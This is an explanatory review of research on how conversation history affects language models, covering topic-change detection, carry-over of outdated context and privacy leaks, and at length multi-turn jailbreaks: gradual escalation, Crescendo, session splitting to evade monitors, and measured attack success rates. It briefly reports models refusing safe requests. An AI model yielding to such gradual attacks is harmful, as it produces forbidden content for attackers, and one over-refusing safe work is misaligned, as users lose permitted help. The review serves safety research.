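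The false alarms may be partly due to the test's design. TopiOCQA's conversations include intentional changes of topic, but the joined version counts those turns as continuations. A model that flags one may be right but scored as wrong, so the 42% for Phi-4 is best read as an upper limit.

GPT-4o-mini and o3 both over-carried in persona chat, apparently for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 92% of the topic changes correctly but listed old messages at all of them. A program that emptied the list whenever the model reported a new topic would have cut its over-carry rate from 100% to about 8%. o3 missed about 30% of the changes and over-carried at 31%, probably mostly at the same turns, although the published figures don't show the overlap. If so, the program would have done little for o3, which mostly listed earlier messages when it took a turn to be a continuation, and doing so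 was reasonable on that reading.

### Why they went wrong

All ten models carried over irrelevant earlier messages more in persona chat than on factual questions. Sinha and colleagues suggest a *continuity bias*, in which training that rewards polite and coherent conversation teaches a model to stay on the earlier topic. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The instructions for the two kinds of conversation also differed. In persona chat, the model had to list messages that were relevant and consistent with the current speaker's persona, and each new topic came with a new persona. A model might have listed an old message only because it sounded like the same person. Small talk gives few clues that the speaker has changed, whereas a factual question usually names something new.

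The format may have contributed to the mismatch between labels and lists. Each model had to write its answer, then the label, then the list, so the label could not guide the answer. Models such as o3 reason before replying and could have decided on the label then. They did better as a group on factual questions, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 that also reasons first wrongly flagged about as many continuations as Phi-4 did.

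Cue phrases helped Llama 3.1 most. In persona chat, the share of topic changes it caught rose from about 48% to 82% when the new topic began with a phrase like "on a different note". Its over-carry rate fell only from 94.5% to 92.7%, so the cue helped it notice changes but did little to help it drop what no longer applied. The cue made little difference to either measure for GPT-4o, which already caught nearly every change. People do not always announce a change of subject, so results with cues are a poor guide to ordinary use.

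The results for late changes are harder to interpret. For most models, the F1 score for changes fell as the join moved further into the conversation, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that late changes are harder to detect. But a longer conversation also has more continuations to flag by mistake, which can lower F1 even if the model is no worse at spotting changes. If a model catches every change and wrongly flags 10% of continuations, its F1 is about 0.91 with one change and two continuations, but 0.5 with one change and twenty. Sinha and colleagues do mention that GPT-4o's recall fell for later changes, which false flags cannot explain. Over-carry rose and fell with no steady trend.

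### Newer models, judged by their answers

Newer models have replaced all ten, and nobody seems to have published results for the replacements on the same two tasks. Several 2026 studies have instead checked newer models' responses for material from earlier in the conversation, which is closer to what a user would notice.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 real conversations from WildChat. In one example, a user asks for code that plots data with one method and later asks for a different method. The model carries over a setting from the old method, which causes a bug. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's 729 replies contained contamination from an earlier reply, and that 39.3% of the conversations had at least one such reply. The researchers checked only some of these judgements by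 hand. The rates also cover much more than changes of topic. In the most common kind of contamination (39 cases), the model stuck to an earlier reply although the user had corrected it or added new details.

To test whether length alone caused the contamination, Huang and colleagues took 96 of the contaminated replies and replaced the model's earlier replies in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 then wrote new replies, and the judge found none of them contaminated. Part of this result was guaranteed, since a model can hardly carry over a mistake that is no longer in its input, but it still shows that a long history does not produce such errors by itself.

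Keeping old replies may lower performance only slightly on average. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with neutral text in place of the model's earlier replies, and performance rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect varied by task. Only 36.4% of the user turns that Huang and colleagues examined made sense without any history, so a model that dropped everything at each new message would often fail.

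*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests persistent memory, supplied in the system instructions as a list of facts about the user. In 200 of its test cases, the user asks about one part of their life and the list includes irrelevant facts from another. According to a judge model, those facts distorted the answer in 4% of cases for GPT-5.2, 13% for GPT-4o and 91% for a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The median across 18 models was 53%.

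These rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. When they randomly shuffled the facts between cases, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level. They also placed 150 of the benchmark's questions at the end of conversations about something else, and failure rates changed little. A change of topic within the chat therefore seems to matter less than whether the stored facts look relevant to the question.

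GPT-5.2 rarely let an irrelevant stored fact into its answer, but it reused its own earlier replies fairly often. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a model may well handle a labelled list of memories better than a transcript that doesn't mark what no longer applies. Adding a memory system does not reliably help. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that such systems retrieve memories even when none is relevant. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory system made some models better and others worse at leaving out unneeded personal details.

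### Where the earlier material sits

Earlier research found that models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used facts from the middle of a long input less reliably than facts near the beginning or end. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) reproduced this pattern by training small models from scratch on two memory tasks, one that required equal recall of everything in the input and one that favoured the most recent items. They suggest that the pattern is an adaptation to the mix of demands in training, not simply a loss of the material in the middle.

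For simple facts, the pattern has faded in newer models. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no sign of it when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered plain factual questions from very long inputs. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found none in Claude with inputs that filled up to 97.5% of the context window. Each question there had one unmistakable answer, and passages only loosely related to a question may still be harder to find.

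*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, keeping track of what currently applies. It used 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, each with between five and more than 40 unrelated turns added. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the sofa and, dozens of turns later, asks for easy-care flowers for the home. The model should take the cat into account and leave out lilies, which are poisonous to cats. In others, the user changes a price several times or refers to something earlier only as "it".

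OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at remembering early details but sometimes gave a price that the user had since replaced. Several models took "it" to mean something recent when the user meant something much earlier. Ye and colleagues kept only about one in six of their candidate tasks, chosen partly for their difficulty, so the low scores are not an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use. They also did not report results without the unrelated turns.

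*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a steeper decline. When models had to track changing information over 100 turns with the full history in their input, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns. Accuracy held up when they worked from a checked summary of the current state.

These results are consistent with each other if models find a fact more easily than they judge whether it still applies. That would be a problem for privacy, because a model can find a short, distinctive fact like Marta's phone number anywhere in its input, but has to infer from the surrounding turns why she gave it.

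### Relevance and leaks

In the Netflix test, GPT-4o listed no earlier messages at 99.8% of the changes between factual conversations. An empty list does not remove anything from the model's input, so the whole first conversation was still in its active context when it wrote its answer.

Noticing a change of topic offers even less protection when somebody asks for the secret. Suppose the chat has moved on to Lisbon and Marta's son asks for the phone number in the boiler message. His request refers back to the earlier subject, so a model that did the Netflix task perfectly would include that message in its list of relevant turns. The list doesn't show whether he is entitled to the number. PrivDrift does test whether models repeat a secret on request, but the two studies have no model in common (both tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, but Netflix's was much smaller), so we don't yet know whether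 models that carry over less outdated context also disclose fewer secrets.

Over-carry is more closely connected to unrequested disclosures. A model that mistakes Marta's message about the lump for relevant context could mention it in an email to her manager about her week away. Even this connection is unproven, because although GPT-4o-mini listed old messages at every topic change in persona chat, its answers may have contained nothing from them.

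The Netflix design could settle this with little extra work. The two halves of a joined persona chat usually come from different people who share the "user" label, like Marta and her son. A researcher could plant a private detail in the first half, check whether it appears in the answer at the join, and ask for it outright a turn later. If the detail turned up more often where the model had listed old messages, the over-carry rate would be a useful warning of leaks.

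## Does a gradual move into a forbidden subject make a model refuse less?

Many models refuse less when a conversation moves gradually into a forbidden subject, although some barely change and a few become more cautious. The effect is probably smaller than the highest published figures, which often also reflect extra attempts and lenient scoring. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a human or model judge scores as having produced forbidden content.

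### The same request with and without a conversation

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured how a preceding conversation affects refusals. They used GPT-5 to write 1,500 scripts, each with five user messages that begin harmlessly and end with a request that a model should refuse. The final request concerns an illegal activity in 1,000 scripts and offensive content in 500. Seven models received each final request once at the end of the conversation and once alone in a new one. The wording was identical, so a consistent difference between a model's two responses must come from the history.

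Another model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the replies, and people decided the few cases it marked as uncertain. These were the attack success rates:

| Model | Illegal activity, alone | Illegal activity, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
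| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o mini complied with 7 of the 1,000 requests about illegal activities when they came alone and with 335 when they followed a conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also complied much more often after a conversation, while GPT-5 Nano's rise of 2.6 percentage points could be chance. Claude 3 Haiku's total rose from 1 to 17, a small but probably real increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied slightly less often. Google's filter blocked some of the requests to Gemini before the model wrote anything, and the researchers counted those as refusals, so the Gemini figures apply to the whole service rather than the model alone.

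The offensive requests are less useful for measuring weakened refusals, since the five OpenAI models already complied with at least 71% of them when they were sent alone. Conversation history raised the rate further for three of these models but lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, so a conversation can also make a model refuse more.

One model each from Anthropic and Google is thin evidence for the divide Kumarappan and Mujoo see between the companies' approaches to safety. The rates also depend on the scripts. The researchers tried many designs and kept those that worked best, so an average conversation would have less effect. The scripts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adjusted each message to the model's last reply might have more effect. The final request included an innocent-sounding reason even when the researchers sent it alone. Without that reason, it might have succeeded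 less often, which would make the gap between a blunt question and a full conversation larger than the table shows.

The comparison is between a history that leads up to the request and no history. It cannot show whether the gradual approach mattered or whether any four earlier messages, such as messages about gardening, would have had the same effect.

### Four ways to spread a request out

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security). They completed their search in August 2026 and sorted 45 multi-turn jailbreaking methods by how the attacker spreads a harmful aim over the conversation. They also considered the *observation scope* each type calls for, which is how much a safety monitor needs to see: one turn, one session, or several sessions together.

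| Type | What the attacker does | What a monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier turns to make the final request look like a natural next step | Usually one whole session |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps the same aim but follows or revises a plan for reaching it | Often one whole session, sometimes one turn |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and uses the results of one to guide the others | The related conversations together |
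| Session splitting | Divides the aim into harmless-looking parts, requests them in separate sessions and combines the answers | Several sessions together |

A method can belong to more than one type. Two reviewers classified the 45 methods independently, agreed on 40, and settled the other five by discussion.

Dialogue escalation is the type closest to a gradual move into a forbidden subject. In session splitting, by contrast, no single conversation has to contain anything the model should refuse. An attacker can therefore succeed without weakening the model's refusals, so a single success rate for all 45 methods would be a poor measure of drift's effect. Li and colleagues tested only the first two types because they found no public implementations of the others that they could separate into components for a controlled experiment.

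### Gradual order or just a longer conversation?

In one experiment, Li and colleagues preceded each harmful request with a series of questions from a collection graded by maliciousness. They ordered the questions from mild to malicious in one version, reused mild questions throughout in another, and mixed the grades irregularly in a third. All three versions had the same number of turns, so a difference in success would have to come from the choice and order of the questions.

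| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

Li and colleagues report that the rising order was the strongest on every model, but on three models one of the alternatives did equally well. On Qwen2, Gemma and ChatGLM, it beat the better alternative by only four to eight percentage points. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 requests per model, so those gaps would be only two to four requests. Only Llama 3's gap of 34 points is clearly too large to be chance.

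Order mattered for the two Vicuna models, even though mild questions throughout worked as well as a gradual rise. The mixed order failed about three times in four, perhaps because an openly malicious question early on made the models more careful. If so, the attacker gained by avoiding that early question rather than by escalating gradually. All seven models are now old, and most are small, so the experiment is better evidence that order can matter than of how much it matters today.

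### Several turns also give several tries

A more basic objection is that an attacker who has five turns may simply have five chances. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each direct request succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, the probability that at least one of $n = 5$ requests succeeds is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. A five-turn attack that succeeds 41% of the time may therefore be no better than asking directly five times, even though it succeeds about four times as often as asking once.

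For a whole set of requests, 41% is an upper limit. Five tries obtain about 41% of the requests only if each one has the same 10% chance of success. If a model always answers one request in ten and never answers the other nine, its average is also 10%, but asking five times changes nothing. Real sets of requests fall between these cases, unless the attacker finds better wording along the way, which would raise $p$.

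Li and colleagues tested the objection by comparing a single direct request with two longer approaches. In the first, the attacker repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal. In the second, the attacker began with safe, related topics and gradually became more direct. The two conversations were about the same length. The fourth column of the table below shows the upper limit for five separate tries, calculated by applying the formula to the direct success rate.

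| Model | One direct request | Repeated after refusals | Limit for five separate tries | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 87% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 47% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 23% | 44% |

Repeating the request raised the direct rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the gradual approach raised it by 39 to 62. By that comparison, repetition accounts for at most a tenth of the gradual approach's effect.

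The comparison may overstate the advantage of the gradual approach, though. The repeated requests were all made in one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals were still in its context and may have made it more likely to refuse again. An attacker could avoid this by starting a new chat for each try. On three of the models, the gradual approach did better than even the upper limit for five such chats, but on DeepSeek-V3 it did worse. Five separate chats would probably fall well short of the limit on DeepSeek-V3 too, since some requests are harder than others, but only a test could confirm this.

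Other researchers made the comparison more even. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper about training automated attackers, gives its single-message attacks roughly as many calls to the target model as its conversations, and at least one of these attacks hides its earlier attempts from the target. *MultiBreak* (2026) gives each kind of attack one attempt at the same harmful aims. Conversations still succeeded more often, and the advantage grew with the number of turns. But a separate program wrote the single messages, so part of the gap may come from one attacker being better than the other.

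The number of tries clearly matters for some methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. Each attack ran first with its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, and another's from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation toward the target, was almost unaffected (24.1% and 24.8%). On GPT-4o, it did slightly better under the limits, at 79.3% against 74.2%.

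Extra tries therefore explain much of the success of methods that search widely or start over, but little of Crescendo's. Zhang and colleagues did not send the same requests directly, so their results do not show how much the conversation adds.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

If a conversation weakens refusals step by step, removing the early steps should make the attack fail. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on successful attacks by two automated methods, each with at most five turns. They deleted the earliest user messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. If $v$ is the original attack's score for harmfulness and $\tilde v_k$ the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, the *effective horizon* is

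$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowed drop. It is the smallest number of closing messages that does about as well as the whole series.

Attacks of three or more turns needed 50% to 60% of their messages on average. In the largest sample, 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 73% with one method and 68% with the other. A two-turn attack needs either one message (50%) or both (100%), so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

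In those cases the attacker had found a request that worked without any history. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may still have needed the deleted turns to find it. This partly supports the objection about repeated tries, because the conversation served as a search for better wording and the model's refusal of the final wording was already weak. In the remaining cases, the earlier message does seem to have changed how the model answered the later one.

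The method probably makes the needed history look somewhat shorter than it is, because a model's replies vary between runs and each shortened version gives the attack another chance to succeed. A five-turn conversation has four shorter versions, and one lucky success among them is enough to reduce the horizon. Running each version several times and requiring most runs to succeed would correct for this.

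An attacker in a conversation can also learn from the model's replies, which gives it an advantage over one that repeats the same request. Li and colleagues compared an attacker with a fixed plan, one that adapted to feedback and one in which language models planned and revised the attack. All had the same number of turns and retries. Their success rates were 54%, 64% and 82% against GPT-4o, and 27%, 34% and 47% against the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash. The more adaptive attackers also had more resources for planning, so the gain does not come from feedback alone. Still, giving two attacks the same number of tries does not make them equal, because a fifth try that draws on four earlier replies is more likely to succeed than a fifth repetition.

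### Errors by the judge

A model usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes affect every rate given so far. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

$$\hat p = sp + f(1-p).$$

If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without a history, the difference between the two measured rates is

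$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = (s-f)(p_1 - p_0).$$

Errors of this kind make a real difference look smaller and cannot create one where none exists.

Kumarappan and Mujoo checked their judge against human labels and found 98% agreement, with two successes missed and four failures counted as successes. The published error rates imply a sample of about 300 replies, 34 of them real successes. The judge therefore caught a share $s \approx 0.94$ of real successes and miscounted a share $f \approx 0.015$ of failures, so measured differences would be about 92% of the true ones. Judge errors alone could produce GPT-4o mini's rise from 0.7% to 33.5% only if the error rate were very different after a conversation.

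The 98% figure from the check is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 11% of the sample were successes, while the judge counted 31% of all replies as successes. The sample seems to have contained too many clear refusals, which are easy to judge. The researchers also told the judge to count any hint of practical help with an illegal act as a success, so a rise in the success rate could include many replies of little use to a criminal. For offensive content, the judge could treat quotation marks or the asterisks used for bold type as signs of compliance, so it might have counted a reply that criticised a hateful opinion under bold headings as a success. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that this rule could inflate the rates, but they report that it made no material difference to the trends when they read replies themselves. The rule applied both with and without a history, so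 it casts more doubt on how high the rates for offensive content were than on how much they changed.

Zhang and colleagues show that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. They compared the rate given by each method's own judge with the rate when they counted only attacks that three different judges all accepted. On GPT-5, Crescendo's rate fell from 24.1% to 19.0%, while Foot-in-the-Door's fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. Li and colleagues used the same style of attack in their comparison with repeated requests. The high rates they found for it are worth rechecking with several judges, especially because gradual conversations are likely to produce the half-helpful replies that judges disagree on.

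Requiring three judges to agree can also miss real successes. If each recognised 90% of them and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would agree on only 73%. The true rates probably lie between the two counts. When tries were limited and all three judges had to agree, the five methods succeeded on GPT-5 in 7.6% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% to 81.1% under their original conditions. Crescendo still succeeded in 67.3% of cases on GPT-4o, so extra tries and lenient judging can't explain all multi-turn success.

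### Results for recent models

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, published a broader comparison, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). It tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single messages each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 2.2% for single messages to 11.2% for multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% on Gemini 3 Pro. It fell on all three of Amazon's Nova models. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports a drop from 34.1% to 7.9% for Nova 2 Lite, the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

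The single messages and the conversations did not contain the same requests, so these figures, unlike Kumarappan and Mujoo's, do not isolate the effect of conversation history. Conley and Chang describe the comparison as "comparative rather than causal". A model that is weak against the particular tricks in the single messages can look as though conversation protects it, as the Nova results illustrate. The multi-turn sample is also smaller than it appears, because the attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and several attacks in one conversation are not independent tests.

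Even so, the results for Google's models are a reason not to call any model immune. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all of Kumarappan and Mujoo's fixed scripts, whereas most of Cisco's attacks, which could adapt to the model's replies, succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. Both the models and the tests differ, so resistance to one set of scripts is a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker can do. Settings also matter. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 44.8 points lower with reasoning on than with it off.

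Cisco tested the models without the system instructions and filters that a finished product may have. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the testing report published with the model) that the safety instructions in its chat application improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Attacks may therefore succeed less often in the application than when an outside tester uses the API.

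According to the same card, Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour is in line with Opus 4.8's, although some replies about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. On a new set of multi-turn tests about elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline replies. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's results are comparable to Sonnet 4.6's overall, but that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in the conversation about where a request is leading.

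OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59%. These figures are not specific to multi-turn attacks, and they compare two models rather than gradual and direct requests to the same model. If 8.5% of requests succeed, the chance of at least one success in five separate tries is at most about 36%.

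Wei and colleagues provide outside figures for several other models released in 2026. They ran one automated five-turn attack with the same 159 requests as Zhang and colleagues. The attack succeeded in 13.8% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 15.1% on Meta's Muse Glimmer, 23.9% on DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and 46.5% on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded in 80.5% of cases on the older Llama 3.3 70B.

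## Why would earlier turns weaken a refusal?

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why earlier turns can weaken a refusal, and several could be true at once. The most direct evidence suggests that a harmless-looking history changes how the model interprets what follows, but it comes from only five conversations with two versions of one small model. For each explanation, researchers have tried at least one intervention, in which they change one thing and observe the result. Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but some of these tested harmless instructions instead of refusals.

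### Training on single exchanges

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests with suitable replies. If most of the examples contain one request and one reply, the model may not learn to refuse the same request at the end of a conversation. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this explanation in *Speak Out of Turn*, writing that one common kind of safety training used single exchanges, while others used conversations that stayed on one subject. Refusals might therefore be weakest when a conversation moves between subjects. Their experiments measured how often models answered harmful requests split over several turns, but not how training affected the results, so this remained a hypothesis.

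If this explanation is right, safety training on single exchanges will do little to protect a model in conversations, and training on conversations will close the gap. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the first prediction. It compares Llama 3 8B with a version that had "circuit breakers", extra training on single exchanges that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. But Crescendo, the gradual attack, still succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts on the version with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the original. Crescendo could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times, so part of its advantage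 may come from extra tries. Testing the second prediction would require two copies of a model that differ only in whether their safety training included conversations.

The mere presence of earlier turns does not seem to weaken refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question on the same subject, with the model's answer, before each harmful request. A detector that reads the model's internal refusal signal responded to 89.5% of the requests, slightly below the 93.0% without the earlier turn. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models that could use software tools. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn test and four refused less often, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, which could have hidden a small effect.

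### Consistency with earlier answers

A model that has answered several related questions may treat the next one as part of the same task. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar idea, continuity bias. If a model tends to stay consistent with its own answers, earlier turns should have less effect when researchers remove those answers or make them look like somebody else's. An early refusal should also make later refusals more likely.

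Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the first prediction on five successful Crescendo conversations. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to classify replies as harmful or harmless. When they put the whole history into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own, the probes' results barely changed and the attack generally still worked. When they instead hid the earlier answers from the model, the probes classified more of the final answer as harmful in some conversations, but their results changed much less in others. The earlier answers can therefore contribute as text, but it seems to matter little that the model wrote them.

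The evidence on early refusals is mixed. In the *SoK* experiment, repeating a request after a refusal gained the attacker very little, as the consistency explanation predicts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models on safe requests that they tend to refuse. Over 20 turns, the share that DeepSeek-R1 answered in full fell from 70% to 56%, so a history can make a model more cautious as well as less. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which examines how models respond when users clarify their intent, found that conversations ended at similar levels of harmfulness whether or not the model had refused outright in the first turn. In a separate statistical analysis, a safer first reply did predict a safer conversation. These are correlations, and the request itself may affect both the first reply and later ones.

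Models can also abandon positions they have defended. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them one of four tasks and then asked the questions again. In the debate task, two models argued for opposing answers. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. These two tasks used questions about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. In the other two tasks, models read long political texts or researched them online, and the questions were about politics. The researchers recorded each model's answers and its behaviour, such as which action it took with a software tool.

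The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts and data.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
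| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated answers after arguing for them in debates, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to stay consistent. But the figures do not show how often refusals weakened, because they combine safety requests with moral dilemmas and count changes in either direction. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety requests and was then more likely to persuade its opponent that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have made it more cautious.

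The researchers also hid the sentences in the reading material that were most closely related to each political question. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 83% to 90% when up to 200 sentences were hidden. The researchers suggest that a text's overall framing matters more than particular facts in it, but say the mechanism is unclear.

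### Early instructions losing influence

System instructions at the start of a conversation may have less effect as the conversation grows. If so, any long history should weaken refusals that depend on those instructions, and repeating the instructions should restore the refusals.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At each round, the researchers asked a test question and used a program to score how well the reply followed the instruction. Over eight rounds, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually began to follow the other copy's instead.

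The researchers then looked at *attention*, the weight a model gives to each piece of its input when it writes the next piece. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system instructions stayed fairly steady within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. To test whether this mattered, they raised that share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and reduced the weight on everything else to match. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better, although stronger settings also lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the instructions before the user's messages also helped, especially later in the conversation.

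This evidence comes from an intervention, but the intervention used an old model and harmless instructions. Training stores much of a model's tendency to refuse in its parameters, which don't get further away as a conversation grows, as earlier text does. Length alone also can't explain why the two Vicuna models in the *SoK* experiment complied far more often after mild questions than after a mixed series of the same length.

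The influence of early instructions may also stop falling after a while. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's predictions depart from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the original goal. If $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give to a possible continuation $y$ at turn $t$, drift is

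$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \ln \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

Drift is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. This kind of drift can occur without a change of subject, and a high value does not always indicate a mistake, since GPT-4.1 can be wrong.

The researchers describe the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

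where $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is limited random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. Suppose that drift starts at 2, that $g(D) = 3 - 0.5D$ and that there is no random variation. These invented numbers give the following values, rounded to two decimal places:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.88 | 5.94 |
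| One reminder after turn 4 ($\delta = 2$) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.75 | 4.88 | 5.44 |
| A weaker reminder after every turn ($\delta = 1$) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 3.97 |

Without a reminder, drift approaches 6, where $g(D)$ is zero. The single reminder lowers drift by 2 at turn 5, but this benefit halves with each further turn. Only the repeated reminder lowers the level where drift settles, from 6 to 4.

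Dongre and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. One was a rewriting task in which later requests increasingly conflicted with the original rules. The other was simulated customer service, with the tested models playing the customers. Drift did not grow steadily in either task. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer service conversations, average drift fell from 5.83 to 5.39 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.82 to 6.38 for Qwen2 7B and from 6.88 to 6.07 for Llama 3.1 70B. A judge model also rated the replies as closer to the goal.

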